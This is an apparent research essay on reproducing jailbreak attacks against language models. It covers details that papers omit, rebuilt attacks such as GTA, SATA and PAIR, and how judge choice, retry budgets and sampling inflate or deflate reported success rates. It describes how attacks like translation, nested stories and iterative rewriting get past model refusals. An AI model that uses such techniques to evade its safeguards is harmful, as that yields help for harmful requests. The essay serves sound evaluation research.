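An engineer who rebuilds an attack from its paper has to decide many things the paper doesn't mention, because a few pages can't describe every choice in a program of several hundred lines. Researchers leave such gaps even when they want others to repeat their work. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi (2026) scored how fully eight papers on agent benchmarks describe their own test runs. The papers averaged 0.38 out of 1, and none fully specified its software environment. Researchers can estimate how much these gaps matter for a jailbreak attack by building it with and without the original code.

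### What papers leave out

*SciReplicate-Bench* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared the algorithms described in 36 papers on language processing with the authors' code. It sorted the missing details into four groups: settings such as batch size, safeguards against numerical errors such as division by zero, design choices such as how to split the data, and coding practices such as when to stop early. Contradictions between a paper and its code were much rarer than omissions. The numerical safeguards hardly matter for attacks that work with ordinary text, but the other three groups have close counterparts in those attacks.

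The simplest omissions are parameter settings. A paper may say that a helper model rewrites the request but not give the model's version or sampling temperature, so the coder uses the library's defaults. If the default temperature is zero, the helper writes nearly the same text each time, and 20 rewrites have little more chance of success than one.

Changes in message formatting are harder to notice because the words stay the same. The coder must decide whether fixed instructions go in the system message or the user's message, and whether earlier turns of a conversation are sent as separate messages or as one block of text. The model may respond differently to each version. When Beyer and colleagues removed the system message in their tests of GCG on Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate fell by 30 percentage points.

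Control flow is easy to describe when every step works but tedious otherwise, so a paper may not explain what happens when the helper model refuses, or whether each new round starts from the best attempt so far or the latest one. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *LMR-BENCH* that agents rebuilding parts of research code sometimes left out the order of iterations, stopping criteria and starting values when the paper only implied them.

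A paper can omit what triggers a retry, how many retries the attack allows, or whether they count towards the attempt budget. Output limits also matter, because a low limit on the target model's response can cut off the part the judge checks for, and a low limit on the helper's output can truncate a rewritten request before the next step uses it.

### Why attacks with many stages suffer more

Suppose an attack has *k* stages, each of which must produce usable output for the next. If each stage works with probability *q*, independently of the others, the whole chain works with probability *q<sup>k</sup>*. Now suppose each stage works 98% of the time in the original and a small omission lowers this to 93% in the copy. An attack with one stage loses 5 points. With ten stages, the two versions work

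$$0.98^{10}\approx 82\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.93^{10}\approx 48\%$$

of the time, so the copy loses about 33 points.

If both versions repeat a failed stage once, each stage works 99.96% of the time in the original and 99.5% in the copy, and the ten-stage difference shrinks to about 4 points. An omitted retry rule can therefore be more damaging than the other omissions, since it determines how much they cost. (The probabilities are made up, and real failures at different stages are probably related.)

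A longer method also gives the coder more chances to guess wrong. If a coder has a 90% chance of guessing each unstated choice correctly, the chance of getting them all right is 73% for three choices and 12% for twenty.

### Five attacks with and without their authors' code

Fang and colleagues tested the effect of omissions by having Jailbreak Foundry build five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper and the authors' repository. The agents could read the original code but did not run it. The mean success rate was 66.5% from the papers alone and 86.3% with the code. The original papers reported a mean of 77.0%.

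| Attack | Lines in module | Published ASR | From paper alone | With authors' code | Gain from code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EquaCode | 118 | 87.1% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 5.3 |
| ABJ | 501 | 82.1% | 81.8% | 87.0% | 5.2 |
| SATA-ELP | 665 | 48.0% | 54.3% | 64.4% | 10.1 |
| SATA-MLM | 665 | 68.0% | 53.2% | 88.0% | 34.8 |
| GTA | 1,385 | 100.0% | 51.4% | 100.0% | 48.6 |

Except for SATA-ELP's, the rates in the paper-alone column come from subtracting the stated gain from the rate with code. The five gains average 20.8 points, but the team reports 19.8. Most of the difference comes from the runs with code, which average 87.1% in the main results table rather than 86.3%.

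The gain was smallest for ABJ and for EquaCode, which writes the request as an equation and a code-completion task. If each run used about 50 requests, chance could easily produce a 5-point difference, but GTA's gain of 48.6 points is far too large to be chance. The team concludes that the benefit grows with an attack's complexity. The two ends of the table fit that conclusion, but the middle fits less well. ABJ gained no more than EquaCode, though its module is four times as long, and the two SATA variants gained very different amounts, though they share one module.

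According to the team, the repositories mainly filled in low-level details and did not add new mechanisms. For example, the code had longer background descriptions for the roles the attack assigns to the model and stricter rules for the model's output format. Such details are easy to leave out of a paper because they don't seem part of the idea.

Using the code from the repositories raised the success rates, but it brought only GTA's copy closer to the published figure. For the other four attacks, the copy built from the paper alone was closer. ABJ's success rate, for example, differed from the published one by 0.3 points without the code and by 4.9 with it. On average, the paper-only copies were 10.5 points below the published rates, and the copies with code were 9.3 points above them.

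Omitted details probably explain only part of SATA-MLM's 35-point gain. SATA-MLM presumably used its own code to measure the published 68.0%, so restoring every missing detail should raise the copy from 53.2% to about 68%, a gain of 15 points. Something else must explain the other 20 points, such as the stronger retries in the new module, a different model version or chance. For GTA, the code raised the rate to the published 100%, so omitted details are a likely explanation for the whole gain.

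The 19.8-point average is also a poor guide to other attacks because of how the team picked the five. It chose recent methods, an older baseline and the attacks with the largest gains over their published rates. Choosing copies that scored unusually high with the code tends to select lucky runs, which exaggerates the difference from runs without the code. Two of the five are variants from the same paper. The median gain, 10.1 points, is less sensitive to extremes but is still affected by how the attacks were selected.

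### The full table, split by access to code

The main results allow a broader comparison because the pipeline built eight of the 30 attacks from text alone. Recalculated from the printed success rates, the gap averages about −4.5 points for those eight and +2.0 for the 22 with code. The difference of 6.4 points is about two and a half standard errors if the attacks are treated as independent. It is in the same direction as the difference in the five-attack test but much smaller.

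The two groups contain different attacks, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Published success rates averaged 90.0% for the eight text-only attacks and 81.8% for the others, so the text-only copies had less room to score above the originals. All three attacks for which GPT-4o replaced human judges are also in the text-only group. Without the two SATA variants, the other group's average difference falls from +2.0 to +0.3.

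Copies made with the original code available came no closer to the published success rates than copies made from the paper's text alone. They missed by 6.2 points on average, in either direction, compared with 5.2 for the text-only copies. Papers published without code may describe their methods more fully, or their methods may be simpler to describe. A controlled test would hide the repositories of all 22 attacks, rebuild each attack from its paper, and run the new and existing copies on the same requests.

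The authors' code may not supply every detail a paper leaves out. The repair pass didn't reduce ISA's 16-point shortfall, even though the pipeline had the repository, the attack builds a single input without searching, and the module is only 110 lines long. The suspected causes, such as message formatting and output limits, lie mostly outside the attack's core logic. Some of these settings may come from a provider's defaults and appear in neither the paper nor the repository.

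An engineer could test the possible causes one at a time, for instance by running the module with three different output limits and keeping everything else the same. Fang and colleagues didn't do this, so chance also remains a possible explanation. If the success rate barely changed under any of the plausible settings, the published figure would become the more likely source of the gap.

### Who fills the gaps

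In Jailbreak Foundry, filling the gaps is mainly the planner's job. The five altered pipelines that lowered ReNeLLM's success rate also rebuilt two other attacks, which makes 15 runs in total. The results for these two were:

| Pipeline | GTA (published 100%) | PUZZLED (published 86.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 100.0% | 79.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 as planner | 46.0% | 82.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 as coder | 98.0% | 84.0% |
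| Kimi K2.5 as auditor | 98.0% | 78.0% |
| No auditor | 98.0% | 74.0% |
| No planner | 94.0% | 72.0% |

With the weaker planner, GTA reached only 46.0%, below the 51.4% that the usual planner achieved from the paper alone. The repository was available in the 46.0% run, so access to the code didn't make up for a bad specification. Removing the planner altogether lowered the result by only 6 points, probably because the coder then had to work out the method itself from the paper and the code. When the coder was given a specification, it was instructed to treat it as correct, even if it was bad.

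PUZZLED, which hides key words in word puzzles, has no usable repository, so the planner had only the paper to work from. The copy scored slightly higher when Kimi, the weaker model, was the planner or coder. If each run used about 50 requests, all the differences for PUZZLED are small enough to be due to chance.

The results for GTA strongly support the team's conclusion that the choice of model matters most for the planner, and those for ReNeLLM support it more weakly. But there is only one result for each combination of attack and pipeline, and the same planner may write a good specification in one run and a bad one in another. Generating several plans with each model for the same paper would show whether Kimi regularly misreads GTA or did so only once.

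The most sensitive role probably depends on the task. *PaperRepro* (2026), which presents a system for checking social-science papers, identifies running the analyses reliably as the main bottleneck on harder cases. An agent that runs existing code needs to interpret less of the method than one that writes the code from a description.

### General tests of rebuilding research

Several benchmarks measure how well agents rebuild published research, and they give agents different amounts of the original code. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) had agents reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch and barred them from using the original code. A language model then graded each result against a list of requirements, which averaged 416 per paper. The best agent in the main experiment, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, met 21.0% of the requirements, weighted by importance. On three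 of the papers, the best attempts by people with doctoral training in machine learning averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1.

Omitted details can't explain most of these low scores, because the benchmark supplies clarifications from each paper's authors. Starace and colleagues found that agents often stopped early and failed to plan their limited time. They also found that the authors' repositories were often incomplete or buggy, which is a problem for any system that treats a repository as the final authority on a method.

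*SciReplicate-Bench* sets a narrower task. The agent gets a paper and its repository with one function missing, and must write a replacement that gives the same output as the original in every test case. The best of the models tested in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did this for 39 of 100 functions.

Xiang and colleagues then measured the effect of omissions directly by adding to the agent's instructions the details that the papers had left out or stated inconsistently. DeepSeek-V3's success rate on the 100 functions rose from 22% to 47%, so it still failed on more than half. GPT-4o mini's rose only from 17% to 22%, and o3-mini's, at its lowest reasoning setting, from 18% to 22%.

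*LMR-BENCH* also removes 28 functions from the working repositories of 23 papers and checks the replacements with unit tests, which run the code on known examples. The best models passed on 12 of the 28. Yan and colleagues attribute 43.1% of the agents' errors to incomplete understanding of the problem. That category includes shallow reading as well as details that the paper only implies, so 43.1% is an upper limit on the share of errors caused by omissions. The researchers also chose well-documented papers with working code, which probably makes omissions look less common than they are. *RECLAIM* (2026) criticises choosing only papers with working code, because the resulting benchmark can't show what happens with papers that lack it.

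The scores from 2025 probably understate what agents can do now. According to *RECLAIM*, recent models have effectively reached the ceiling of CORE-Bench, in which agents rerun a paper's released code. Some newer work on writing code from scratch, such as *ReproAgent* (2026), uses a lighter version of PaperBench that grades the code without running the experiments. Scores on that version can be much higher than on the full benchmark. In 2025, o1 scored 43.4% on the lighter version and 24.4% on the full one with the same agent design, and its scores on the two correlated only weakly.

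Complete reproductions are still uncommon when agents have to build the workflow themselves. In *PAPERBENCHX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested ten agent configurations on 93 tasks from 12 research areas. The best earned 59.08% in partial credit but fully reproduced only 13 tasks (13.98%), so an agent can get most of a method right and still fail to produce the published result. Validation was the weakest stage.

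*AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) separates omissions from other causes of failed reproductions. Its agent, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 claims from 20 papers. Of the 420 claims it failed to reproduce, 251 failed because of problems with the data and 47 (11.2% of the failures and about 2% of all claims) because the paper didn't specify the analysis well enough. Jailbreak papers probably have a different mix of causes, since their datasets are short public lists of requests and most of the difficulty is in the procedure.

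### Are jailbreak attacks easier to rebuild?

Fang and colleagues argue that jailbreak papers are unusually hard for general-purpose coding agents to reproduce, because small choices in sampling, refusal checks and judging affect the result. They say their shared library removes most of this difficulty, and claim "near-perfect executability and reproduction" as a result.

There are good reasons to expect an advantage. An attack on an existing model needs no training run, and its core can be as short as DeepInception's 18 lines. Shared code also removes many chances to make the same mistake separately in 30 modules. The best evidence comes from the eight attacks that the pipeline built from text alone. Only one of them missed its published rate by more than 10 points.

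The high scores can't show how much of this is due to the library. Jailbreak Foundry used newer models than the 2025 benchmarks did and had the original code for most attacks. It also tried to match only one success rate per attack, whereas PaperBench grades hundreds of requirements per paper. The team didn't try the same papers with a general-purpose agent or with its own agents without the library. Either experiment would test the claim much more directly.

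Both GTA runs also used the library, but the success rate still halved when the agents lost access to the repository. Shared code can send a message and retry a failed call, but it can't supply the missing steps of a multi-turn method. It can even introduce differences if its default output limit or message format differs from the original. The claim is therefore convincing for attacks that fill in a template the paper prints in full, but much less convincing for attacks with many stages and no published code.

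## How much the judge changes the success rate

Two teams using different judges can report success rates that differ by tens of percentage points, even if the rebuilt attack performs every step of the original and gets exactly the same responses from the target model. The size of the difference depends on the mistakes each judge tends to make and how often the attack produces responses that cause those mistakes.

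### Four kinds of judge

*JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed nearly 90 jailbreak papers from May 2023 to April 2024 and sorted their judges into four kinds. The most common kind was a language model with written instructions. Lists of refusal phrases came second, at 23.1%, ahead of human judges and trained classifiers.

A refusal-phrase list takes almost no compute to run, but it counts gibberish and off-topic answers as successes because they contain no phrase such as "I am sorry". It also counts a complete answer as a failure if the answer contains a listed word such as "illegal". Teams write their own lists, which vary. Ran and colleagues tested eleven of them on human-labelled responses. Ten lists found between 85% and 99% of the real successes, and the other found almost none.

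Trained classifiers can misjudge responses unlike the labelled examples they learned from. Commercial moderation services are also classifiers, but their developers built them to catch openly hateful or violent language, so they can miss a polite answer that helps with a harmful request. OpenAI's service flagged 9% of the real successes in one of the survey's two test sets and 3% in the other.

A prompted language model reads the request, the response and a set of instructions, then gives a verdict or a score. It can recognise an off-topic answer, but its verdicts depend on the wording of the instructions and on which model is used. Providers also update their models, so the same judge may grade differently a year later. Some models refuse to grade harmful text, which leaves gaps in the data.

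Human judges come closest to the intended definition of success, but they are expensive and don't always agree. In *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts independently labeled 700 responses and agreed on 93.43% of them. If all their disagreements went in the same direction, their success rates would differ by 6.6 percentage points. By comparison, the success rates of the thirty rebuilt attacks were above or below the published rates by about 5.9 points on average.

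### From a true rate to a reported one

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. Precision is the share of the responses it counts as successes that really are successes. Recall is the share of the real successes that it finds. If the true success rate is α and the attack gets one response per request, the reported rate is

$$r=\alpha\cdot\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}.$$

If an attack actually succeeds on 40 of 100 requests, a judge with a recall of 0.9 correctly labels 36 of them as successes. If its precision is 0.75, those 36 are three quarters of all the responses it labels as successes, so the total is 48 and the measured success rate is 48%. A judge with perfect precision and a recall of 0.5 would give a measured rate of 20%.

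The same calculation shows how much the judge's instructions affect the reported success rate. Ran and colleagues tested two published sets of instructions for OpenAI's chat models, either of which a paper could describe as "a GPT judge". People had labelled about 58% of the test responses as successes. The first set had a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.92, which corresponds to a reported rate of about 85%. The second had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.69, which corresponds to about 43%.

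Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared a classifier and three prompted models on 596 responses from HarmBench, each labelled by three people. The last column below isn't in the paper but follows from its figures:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | – | – | 45.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 52.9% |
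| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3.0% |

These results show that a judge can look trustworthy on precision alone and still give a success rate of 8% where people find 45%. This isn't evidence that prompted models in general miss most successes, because the models tested were small and Gao acknowledges that the untuned instructions may account for part of their low recall. The classifier also had an advantage, because HarmBench's developers built this set of responses to validate it.

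Gao recommends that every paper name its judge and report the judge's precision and recall on a human-labelled sample of the same data. Authors should also test whether harmless text placed around a response changes the verdict, and should prefer a dedicated classifier to a prompted model. The remaining recommendation is to print a corrected success rate beside the raw one:

$$\text{corrected ASR}\approx\text{reported ASR}\times\text{precision}.$$

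Multiplying by precision lowers the success rate from 52.9% to 44.1% for the HarmBench classifier, close to the human figure. For Qwen2.5-7B, it lowers the rate from 8.4% to 7.9%, because it removes false alarms but can't restore the successes that the judge missed. Gao also makes this point.

The correction has another weakness. Precision depends on how many real successes there are to find, so a value measured on one attack may be wrong for the next. In Gao's data the classifier wrongly passed about 16% of failures. Suppose it made mistakes at the same rates on an attack with a true success rate of 10%. It would report 24%, and multiplying by 0.835 would give 20%, still twice the truth. For an attack with a true rate of 90%, it would report 89%, which is nearly right, and the correction would lower that to 75%. A safer correction rearranges Chouldechova and colleagues' formula for the expected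 rate, with recall in place of TPR:

$$\alpha=\frac{r-\text{FPR}}{\text{recall}-\text{FPR}}.$$

Even this assumes that the judge errs equally often on every attack's responses, so Gao's advice to measure on the same data matters more than the choice of formula.

Newer judges reportedly agree more closely with people. *JailMeter* (2026) reports 97.27% accuracy for a system that extracts the relevant evidence from a response before judging it. Its developers measured this on their own labelled set, so its accuracy on a newly rebuilt attack still needs checking. When most attacks fail, a judge can also have high accuracy while missing most of the successes. One of the phrase lists in the 2024 survey classified 70% of the responses in one test set correctly but found only 4% of the successes.

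### Answers with nothing in them

In 2023, Yong and colleagues reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time. They printed the opening of a response to a request about explosives, and it looked like the start of real instructions. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly, Lu and colleagues sent the same request to GPT-4 and collected three complete responses. All three began much like the printed one, but none contained usable information.

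The attack had therefore worked as described, in that GPT-4 didn't refuse. Whether it succeeded depends on whether an empty answer counts as a success. The repeat covered only one request and three responses, which is too few to correct the 43% figure, but it shows how an excerpt can make an empty answer look dangerous.

Souly and colleagues are the usual source for the claim that published success rates are exaggerated. They write that substantial exaggeration is "perhaps more common than not" among developers of attacks. Their main evidence is a comparison of judges with people. Five labellers scored 1,361 responses, produced with 17 attacks on four models, and the team took the median score for each response on a scale from 0 to 1. It then measured how far each automated judge was above or below the labellers on average:

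| Judge | Average difference from human scores |
|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase list | +0.484 |
| PAIR's prompted judge | +0.152 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 |
| StrongREJECT instructions with GPT-4o mini | +0.012 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.161 |

Under the StrongREJECT instructions, the judge decides whether a response refuses and rates how specific and convincing it is. A refusal scores 0. Any other response gets the average of the two ratings, each rescaled from 0 to 1. The StrongREJECT team designed and tested this judge itself, but the HarmBench classifier came from elsewhere and did about as well on average. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than people usually cite. Papers that judged responses by refusal phrases or with loose instructions probably overstated their success rates, but papers with a better judge may not have.

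Souly and colleagues attribute the difference to a loss of ability. Disguising a request, for instance by translating or encoding it, makes the model less likely to refuse but also makes the task harder. They tested this explanation with 37 attacks in two experiments. In the first, they sent disguised harmful requests to Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training, so that refusals would not affect the results. In the second, they applied the same disguises to 171 ordinary exam questions and sent them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the attacks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to produce worse answers. A judge that checks only for refusals will therefore overrate the attacks that damage the answers most.

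### From first place to last

Translation attacks show how far this can go. Nguyen and colleagues graded eight attacks on three open models with a refusal-phrase list, a trained classifier, and a Qwen3 model following the StrongREJECT instructions. Averaged over the three models, the success rates were:

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
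| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| PAP (persuasive wording) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Examples of compliance | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

Translation was the most successful attack according to the phrase list and the classifier, but the least successful according to Qwen3. Qwen3 judged it successful in 4 of 150 cases, compared with 12 of 150 when the team sent the requests with no attack.

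The responses explain most of this. The team translated each request into four languages and the replies back into English. For Vicuna, the researchers read the reply that a scoring model had picked for each request, and 31 of the 50 just repeated the request in English. Vicuna apparently took the foreign text as something to translate. These replies contain no refusal phrase, so they pass the word check. They also contain the harmful request, which may be why the classifier passed so many of them.

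Huang and colleagues found the same weakness in other judges. They collected responses that merely rephrase the request and measured how often each judge counted them as successes. The rate was 87.63% for a refusal-phrase list, 63.57% for the HarmBench classifier and 16.53% for the StrongREJECT instructions. These percentages are approximate because a language model selected the responses, and a few did contain some harmful information. The HarmBench classifier was almost unbiased on average in the StrongREJECT comparison, but it can be badly wrong about this type of response, so it will inflate the success rates of attacks that mostly produce such responses.

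Choosing among several replies makes false alarms worse. The phrase list counted a translated request as a success if any of the four replies lacked a refusal phrase. If a judge wrongly passes a share *f* of failed replies, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in *K* replies is

$$1-(1-f)^K.$$

With *f* = 50% and four replies, the rate is 94%. Nguyen and colleagues give a less extreme case, in which a judge that mistakes 1% of failures for successes and sees 50 replies per request would report a success rate of about 39.5% for an attack that never works. A judge checked on single replies may therefore be much less reliable when it grades the best of many.

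Judges differ in more than strictness. The classifier marked none of DeepInception's 150 responses as successful, while Qwen3 marked 56. The classifier may not recognise harmful content inside DeepInception's nested stories. GuidedBench's prompted judges also missed real successes because of the responses' style. PAIR's responses often carry safety warnings or an educational framing, and DeepInception's contain a lot of irrelevant plot.

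The study by Nguyen and colleagues doesn't show which judge was right. It used only 50 requests and had no independent human labels for the responses. It's also unclear which replies each judge received, so some of the differences may come from how the replies were selected. The Qwen3 model that graded the results had also written PAP's persuasive wordings and guided PAIR's search. It gave all 50 requests a perfect score for PAP on Vicuna, and those scores deserve a human check before anyone calls PAP the strongest attack.

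We also can't assume that Qwen3 is as accurate a judge as GPT-4o mini was in the tests by Souly and colleagues. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, gave the StrongREJECT instructions to three small models and compared their scores with the human scores from the original study. The average error was between 0.240 and 0.389 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.077 for GPT-4o mini. The small models also gave clear refusals in another dataset an average score of about 0.3, although the formula sets a refusal to zero, so either they often failed to mark refusals or the team's code departed from the formula. Qwen3 is larger than these three models and may do better, but nobody has tested it. Still, the manual reading of Vicuna's replies supports its low score for translation.

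### What a lower figure measures

GuidedBench has produced some of the lowest success rates for well-known attacks. Huang and colleagues reviewed 37 jailbreak papers and tested ten attacks on five models. For each of 200 questions, they listed the points a useful answer must contain, an average of 4.3 per question. A language model then checks whether a response contains each point, which requires less judgment than deciding whether the response is harmful overall. Scores from different judging models varied less than a fifth as much with this method as with the StrongREJECT instructions.

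The best attack, AutoDAN, reached about 30% on GuidedBench, while some of the tested attacks had published rates above 90%. These figures measure different things, because GuidedBench's rate is the average share of points that the responses cover. If every response covered three of ten points, GuidedBench would report 30%, while a judge that accepts partial help could correctly report 100% by its own definition. GuidedBench's question set is also stricter, because it includes only questions that the target models refuse without an attack.

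Souly and colleagues' comparison with published rates has a similar problem. They ran the 37 attacks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, and the scores were usually far below those in the original papers. But they had changed the requests, the judge and, in most cases, the target model. Their scores are also averages of graded responses, so ten half-useful answers score the same as five perfect ones and five refusals. The drop is consistent with exaggeration in the original papers, but it doesn't measure how much of the difference comes from the judge.

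### When the judge also steers the attack

Some attacks use a judge while they run, as PAIR does to decide whether to stop or what to try next. Changing that judge changes which inputs the attack tries and which response it returns.

Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a useful answer and a 30% chance of producing an empty one that a lenient judge accepts. The attack may try ten times and stops when its judge reports a success. With an accurate judge inside the attack, it finds a useful answer for

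$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%$$

of requests. With the lenient judge, it stops at the first answer of either kind, which happens for 99% of requests, but only a quarter of those answers are useful. The true success rate falls to 25%, although the lenient judge reports 99%. A strict judge applied afterwards can't recover the other 40 points, because the attack stopped before it found those answers. (The probabilities are made up, and PAIR's attempts are not independent.)

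A judge with low recall misses successful jailbreaks, so the attack continues until it runs out of attempts and may return a worse response than one it already had.

Davis and colleagues report an 82-point range in success rates from changing only the judging model. They ran I-GCG, an improved version of GCG, against the open model Qwen2-7B with 50 AdvBench requests, and gave three judging models the same yes-or-no question. The reported success rate was 6% with Qwen 3.5 9B, 10% with Ministral 3 8B and 88% with Gemma 4 12B. But each judging model also steered the attack, so the three figures come from separate runs with different responses, and the range reflects differences in both steering and scoring.

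Their tests on fixed responses roughly indicate how much scoring alone contributes. Given the same question about the 596 HarmBench responses that Gao also used, Qwen counted 1.2% as successes, Ministral 2.5% and Gemma 36.4%, whereas people counted 45.3%. Gemma found 58.5% of the real successes and Qwen 1.4%. At those error rates, Gemma and Qwen could differ by at most 57 points, even if every response were a real success. The other 25 points or more in the I-GCG result must have another source. Steering is one possibility, and Gemma may also have been more lenient towards I-GCG's responses than towards HarmBench's. With 50 requests, chance can add several points.

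The results for PAP suggest that scoring alone can change the success rate a great deal. PAP rewrites each request once and doesn't use a judge to guide a search, but its success rate was 0% with Qwen as the judge, 2% with Ministral and 64% with Gemma.

Davis and colleagues propose a judge whose results depend less on the model behind it. A language model sees only the response and guesses what request it would answer. A second call to the model writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different. For each decoy, the model then decides whether the guess, the decoy or neither asks for the same thing as the original. The response counts as a success if the guess wins most of these comparisons. For I-GCG, this narrowed the range of success rates from 82 points to 12 (36% to 48%). The method is deliberately cautious, and on the HarmBench responses it found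 only 39% to 71% of the real successes, depending on the model. It makes results from different teams more comparable, but the success rates will tend to be too low.

An engineer rebuilding an attack of this kind has to match both the judge that steers the attack and the judge that grades the final responses. If the engineer keeps the paper's final judge but replaces the steering judge with a cheaper model, the settings look matched in the results table even though the attack has changed. To measure the effect of each judge separately, the engineer can save the responses from a run and regrade them with a different final judge, then rerun the attack with a new steering judge and grade the results with the original final judge.

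### Should a faithful copy score lower?

If published rates are often exaggerated, it may seem that a faithful copy should score below them. That follows only if the team testing the copy uses a stricter judge, because a lenient judge inflates the original's rate and a faithful copy's rate alike. A made-up example shows the possible comparisons:

| | Refusal-phrase list | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
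| Original attack | 90% | 40% |
| Faithful copy | 90% | 40% |
| Damaged copy that avoids refusals but gets emptier answers | 90% | 20% |

A reader who compared the original's 90% with the faithful copy's 40% would wrongly conclude that the copy had a serious fault. The opposite mistake is possible with the damaged copy, because the phrase list gives it the published rate although its answers are useful only half as often as the original's. A lenient judge can therefore confirm that a copy avoids refusals as often as the original did, but it can't detect a fault that affects only the quality of the answers.

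When Fang and colleagues rebuilt the thirty attacks, they kept each paper's own judge where they could, so faithful copies should have matched the published rates whether or not those rates were exaggerated. The gaps between the rebuilt and published rates, some positive and some negative, average close to zero, but this doesn't refute Souly and colleagues' claim that published rates are exaggerated. The low StrongREJECT scores also aren't evidence that the copies are unfaithful.

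A change of judge can also raise the rate. PAIR's published 48% success rate on GPT-4 came from Llama Guard's judgments. When Ran and colleagues tested the original version of Llama Guard, it identified only 54% of the real successes in one set of responses and 29% in the other. A GPT-4 judge might well have produced a higher rate on the same PAIR responses, which could explain part of the gap between 48% and the other published figure of 62%, although the requests also differed.

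To settle such cases directly, researchers can grade the original responses and the copy's responses with both judges. Differences between the judges' scores for the same responses come from the judging, while differences between the two sets of responses under one judge come from the attack, the target model or chance. Cost is rarely an obstacle. Souly and colleagues could run and grade a dozen attacks on all 313 of their requests for less than a dollar. But the comparison is possible only if the original authors saved the full responses and will share them.

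## How much attempts, sampling and model versions change the success rate

A faithful copy of an attack, graded by the original judge, can still have a different success rate from the published one. It may get more or fewer tries per request, the software may sample responses differently, or the company that runs the target model may have changed or withdrawn that model.

### More tries, higher rates

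Suppose each try at a request succeeds with probability *p*, and no try affects another. One try fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *K* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$P(\text{success within }K\text{ tries})=1-(1-p)^K.$$

If each try has a 1% chance of success, 90 tries give a success rate of about 60%, as Nguyen and colleagues calculate, and nine tries give about 9%. PAIR had 90 tries in its own paper and nine in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment.

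Allowing many tries per request can also hide a fault in the copy. Suppose the original attack succeeds on 10% of tries and the copy on only 5%. With ten tries per request, their success rates are 65% and 40%, so the fault is obvious. With 90 tries, the rates are 99.99% and 99%, and the fault is easy to miss. Comparing the two at several numbers of tries is therefore a better test than comparing them only at the largest.

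The formula can be badly wrong for real attacks. PAIR uses each response to revise its next prompt, so later tries may be more likely to succeed than earlier ones. If the target model always picks the most probable next token, sending the same input again should not raise the success rate.

Requests also differ in difficulty, so the formula can't be applied to their average chance of success. If half the requests succeed on 20% of tries and the other half never succeed, the average is 10%, and the formula predicts that 65% of requests will succeed within ten tries. The true rate is 45%, because more tries don't help with the second half.

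### One try and eighty tries on the same requests

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, measured how much this matters as part of a study of defences. They ran 19 attacks on six undefended models with the 100 JailbreakBench requests and the HarmBench judge, and also sent the requests with no attack at all. The target models' temperature was 1, so repeated tries could give different responses. For the plain requests, the success rates were as follows. The last column isn't in the paper but applies the formula to the one-try rate:

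| Target model | One try | 5 tries | 15 tries | 36 tries | 80 tries | Formula for 80 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 32.9% | 58% | 83% | 94% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.7% | 46% | 56% | 63% | 67% | over 99.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 16% | 22% | 26% | 27% | 99.7% |
| GPT-4o | 4.6% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 11% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.5% | 5% | 5% | 6% | 9% | 94.4% |

Vicuna and GPT-3.5 have almost the same success rate with one try, but their rates differ by 31 points after 80 tries. Vicuna eventually gives nearly every request an answer that the judge accepts, whereas GPT-3.5 answers some requests often and others almost never. For Claude Sonnet 4, an extreme case, the formula predicts 94% but the measured rate is 9%. An engineer therefore can't calculate the copy's expected 80-try rate from the published one-try rate alone, or the reverse.

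Attacks show the same pattern. One that Luo and Han call Adaptive, which adds a fixed template and suffix to each request, succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4 in 11.9% of single tries and on 44% of requests within 15 tries. On GPT-3.5, it succeeded in 92.7% of single tries and on 100% of requests within 15 tries.

Luo and Han report a one-run success rate for every attack, but a run uses each of an attack's variants once, so the rate reflects a single try only for attacks with one variant. A run of GPTFuzzer uses the full budget of 80 queries, while a run of ReNeLLM uses 20. GPTFuzzer's one-run rate averages 49.2% across the six models, slightly above ReNeLLM's 48.3%. When both may use 80 queries, ReNeLLM reaches 76.2% and GPTFuzzer stays at 49.2%.

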